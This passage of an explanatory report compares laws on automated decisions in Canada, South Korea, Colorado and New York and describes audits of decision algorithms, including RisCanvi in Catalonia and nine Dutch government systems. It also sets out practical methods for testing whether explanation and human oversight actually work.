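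A business that passes the test by truly involving a person is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to give notice and to explain the decision on request. This exemption is harder to justify, because a rejected job applicant may want an explanation just as much when a recruiter has considered the software's ranking carefully. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

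South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a single class of "high-impact" AI instead of Canada's four levels. It includes systems used in hiring, loan assessments, health care and some public services. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. They must also prepare to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, but only as far as is technically feasible. A company whose model is complex enough could use that exception to explain very little, whereas the EU's Court of Justice did not accept complexity as an excuse in CK's case. The Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

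Colorado's 2024 AI law would have covered legal services, along with employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other fields. It would have entitled people to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. This combination suits someone like the loan applicant with a disputed missed payment, who needs the reason, then the correction, then a new decision.

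Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. In May 2026, before any of these duties applied, the legislature appears to have replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The list of covered decisions may also have changed, so anyone relying on Colorado's rules, particularly for legal services, should check the current statute.

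## Audits of systems in use

Canadian departments score their own systems, mostly before launch. An audit examines a system and the organisation using it against stated criteria, and ideally the auditor has no stake in the result.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs specific criteria, because two auditors looking at the same facts are then more likely to agree. For example, "the rates of wrong refusals for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points" is a better criterion than "the system must be fair". The auditor then needs access to whatever the criteria cover, such as the software, the case files or the staff. Her evidence should let someone else check her conclusion, so a log of 500 decisions is better evidence than a manager's assurance that staff review everything. She also needs to be independent, with no reason to prefer one result over another.

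Auditors can examine a model, a decision process or an organisation, and a good result for one is weak evidence that the others are sound. HMRC's Child Benefit exercise had problems at all three levels.

| What the auditor examines | Main question | Typical evidence | Problem at HMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or rule | How often is the output right, and for whom? | Outputs compared with known answers | People who returned through Ireland appeared never to have come back |
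| Decision process | What do staff do with the output before it affects someone? | Case files, logs, observation | Staff suspended payments before searching payroll records |
| Organisation | Who is responsible, and how would they notice a problem? | Contracts, minutes, complaints, interviews | The exercise had no single senior owner |

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

The prison service in Catalonia has used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to Euronews (2024), a University of Barcelona team developed it at the Catalan government's request, at first for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders. It now assesses all prisoners for several kinds of reoffending. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, but the judge makes the final decision, as with COMPAS.

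An official at the Catalan justice department confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi had gone eleven years without an external audit (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, later carried out an adversarial audit, which outsiders do without relying on the owner's cooperation. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, the auditors interviewed prisoners and people who work inside and outside the justice system, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors.

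Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough. Prisoners often did not know how the tool had classified them and had no legal support to challenge it. Lawyers and psychologists who worked with the tool often did not fully understand it. Staff changed its results in fewer than 5% of cases, which Eticas took as a sign of minimal human intervention.

A rate this low could also mean the tool is rarely wrong. The interviews make Eticas' interpretation more plausible, since people who do not understand a tool will struggle to correct it.

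Interviews are good evidence that prisoners do not know their classification, and they require no access to the software. Eticas' claim that the risk factors correlate in arbitrary ways is harder to establish from outside, because two prisoners may look alike in public data but differ in a fact only the prison has recorded. Eticas also found that RisCanvi falls short of the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and oversight, but those requirements do not apply yet and may not apply to public systems already in use until August 2030.

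Both auditors' independence can be questioned. Eticas' founder, Gemma Galdón, had told El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi could contribute to discrimination by overestimating how dangerous some disadvantaged prisoners were. According to the same article, university researchers studying the tool had so far found no sign of bias. The Catalan justice department, which published an audit in January 2024 (Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi*, 2024), has an obvious interest in defending its tool. An auditor whom both sides accept, with access to a few hundred anonymised files, could settle more than either side can alone.

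Auditing the algorithm would also have missed a serious problem in how prisons use it. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, for 5,785 (79%) of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022, staff had either not done a risk assessment or had let it expire after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025 to improve its predictions. It is unclear whether Eticas' audit influenced this plan, and a better algorithm will not help where staff have no current assessment to consult.

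### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits public spending, had much better access. In May 2022 it published *Algoritmes getoetst*, an audit of nine algorithms. The auditors chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or seemed likely to cause trouble, so the results do not describe government algorithms in general. Four of the nine could approve applications by themselves: those for rent allowance, state pensions, pandemic support for businesses, and medical fitness to drive.

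The criteria came from a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit had published a year earlier with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics, and draws on existing laws and standards. Each organisation had to explain and document how it limited each risk. At least two auditors rated every safeguard, and the organisation could respond before the rating became final. A single high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

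Three algorithms passed: one for fitness to drive, one that matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, and one that alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. The algorithms for rent allowance, pensions and business support failed mainly because the organisations could not show that only authorised staff had access to the data and the code. Someone with access to the code could change it in ways that affect thousands of decisions.

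The police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity documents failed on several points. The police predicted crime from historical data without checking for bias, although past patrols may have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. The identity agency had bought software that judges passport photos, but its contract had no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency therefore could not find out which features the software used or check whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often. The model was technically complex, but a better contract could have given the agency at least some of this information.

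The auditors reported less about whether explanation and oversight worked. For the four algorithms that could approve applications, they found that applicants got some insight into the reasons, for example in a letter, and could object. Officials made every decision to refuse business support. But the agency responsible had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it had decided those applications correctly. The framework's questions on governance, the model and privacy do not cover how many errors officials catch, so an algorithm could probably pass even if officials accepted its advice without checking it.

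The state secretary for digitalisation promised to address the shortcomings. She first asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit, and they thought it was, for the time being. Several organisations disputed the findings, and the court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The first audit evidently did not lead to routine checks across government. In October 2024 the court reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register.

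### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

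The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The ratio does not show whether the gap is due to discrimination or, say, a difference in relevant experience. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

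The impact ratio also does not measure explanation or oversight. A program that chose 35% of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group, yet nobody could give a rejected applicant a reason. The tool's ratio stays at 0.75 whether recruiters reread every application it rejects or none of them. The notice provides little explanation either, because candidates learn in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses but do not learn afterwards why it rejected them.

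Many employers can avoid the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and many lack the race and gender data an audit requires.

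In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, which did not audit any hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had relied mainly on complaints to find them and had received very few.

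The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors, whom employers hire. Even the higher count probably understates non-compliance, because the 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit, which excluded companies that had ignored the law completely.

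The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up procedures for finding violations without a complaint. Its position may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities, and describes its larger budget and staff, its new research division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement.

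Other states have copied parts of the law without adding a right to reasons. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that from October 2027 Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits. An earlier version of its bill would have entitled rejected applicants to the core reasons for the decision, but legislators removed this provision.

### Evidence about explanation and oversight

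New York's bias audits do not cover explanation or oversight, and the Dutch auditors mostly checked whether an organisation had made arrangements for explanation and oversight. An auditor who wants to know whether those arrangements work has to collect other evidence. For example, a benefits office might refuse 10,000 applications a year, with software recommending each decision and officials confirming or overriding it.

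**Explanations.** The auditor draws 200 refusal letters at random, changes the fact in each application that the letter gives as the main reason, and runs the application again. The recommendation should change each time. If it changes for only 180 letters, the other 20 are probably misleading. Some of the 180 may be misleading too, because a letter can include one real cause and omit another, so the auditor should also change facts that the letters do not mention. If an official refused the application for a reason of her own, the auditor has to compare the letter with her notes instead.

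An accurate explanation may still be useless to the person who receives it. To check, the auditor can ask 50 recipients what they would have to prove to change the decision, then compare their answers with the files. Asking whether the decision letter was clear is easier but less reliable, because people can wrongly believe they understood it. The number of applicants who correct a record is also hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the records are accurate or that the letters do not identify the record that mattered.

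**Override rates.** An office's average override rate can hide large differences between officials. If ten officials handle equal numbers of cases, an average of 5% could mean that each overrides about one recommendation in 20, or that one overrides half and the other nine override none. The rate also becomes less informative if managers set a target for it, because officials can meet the target by overriding recommendations in borderline cases.

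**Time per case.** Auditors can use the time spent on a case to detect a missing review, but not to confirm that one took place. If reading a file takes at least four minutes and an official confirms most refusals within 20 seconds, she cannot be reading those files. An official who averages ten minutes may be reading carefully, or she may leave files open while she answers the phone. A short time can also be enough for some cases, as in the knee experiment, where clinicians did well in nine seconds per scan.

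**Planted errors** directly measure how many errors officials catch, but only errors of the kinds that someone thought to plant. An HMRC auditor who did not know that the data had a gap at the Irish land border would not have planted a case in which the claimant came home across it.

**Appeals.** Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people refused appeal, and 120 of them win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 60% success rate can't be applied to all refusals. Other refusals may also be wrong but never appealed. To estimate how many, the auditor can have experienced officials decide 300 of the other 9,800 cases again, without seeing the original decision. If they find that 30 of the 300 refusals were wrong, there are probably about 980 wrong refusals that nobody appealed, and appeals corrected only about 11% of all wrong refusals. The auditor should also file some test appeals,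 as the Comptroller did with complaints, to see whether they reach anyone.

The measures are more informative together. If officials override 2% of recommendations, spend 20 seconds on each and miss most planted errors, they are almost certainly approving the software's output without checking it. If they override 2% but catch most planted errors, the software is probably accurate.

All this requires more access than outside auditors such as Eticas usually have. The office must let the auditor run altered applications, read case files and see the logs. If it buys its software, it must write these rights into the contract, which the Dutch identity agency failed to do.

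### Costs and box-ticking

On 8 April 2025, the research network Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association held a workshop in London for researchers, policymakers and companies. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on the workshop and lessons from earlier research programmes, reports broad agreement on principles, including explainability and human oversight. These principles remained difficult to put into practice, particularly in regulated fields such as healthcare and law. General frameworks covered only parts of a problem, and people still had to link each principle to something measurable in each case.

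Participants wanted compliance assessments to be more than "box-ticking". They thought the field had plenty of metrics but no coherent way of connecting them to legal requirements. For example, an employer can calculate New York's impact ratio to two decimal places and still not know whether the result is acceptable. Schloss Dagstuhl's *AI Governance* (2026), which came out of a later seminar, similarly notes that tools such as audit templates only partly reflect what the law requires.

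Cost is another obstacle to audits. They need expertise that small organisations often lack, while large technology companies often have formal ethics committees. Responsible AI UK sees an opportunity in automated tools that would make bias tests cheaper. These tools would help auditors calculate impact ratios, which a spreadsheet can do, but would help much less with checking oversight, because people have to reread the files. Deciding 300 refusals again at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of one official's time. A government office can afford that, but a small employer may not be able to. If automation makes only the bias tests cheap, auditors may neglect the rest of the audit.

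The workshop's most practical suggestion was to borrow from IDEAL, a framework used in surgery. Under IDEAL, developers test a surgical robot before using it on patients, then try it on a few people and learn from the results, and only then run large randomised trials with close monitoring. They record failures as well as successes. A benefits office could test its letters and officials on old files, then on a few hundred live cases, before using the system for everyone. It would have to keep the process the same between stages or retest it after a change.
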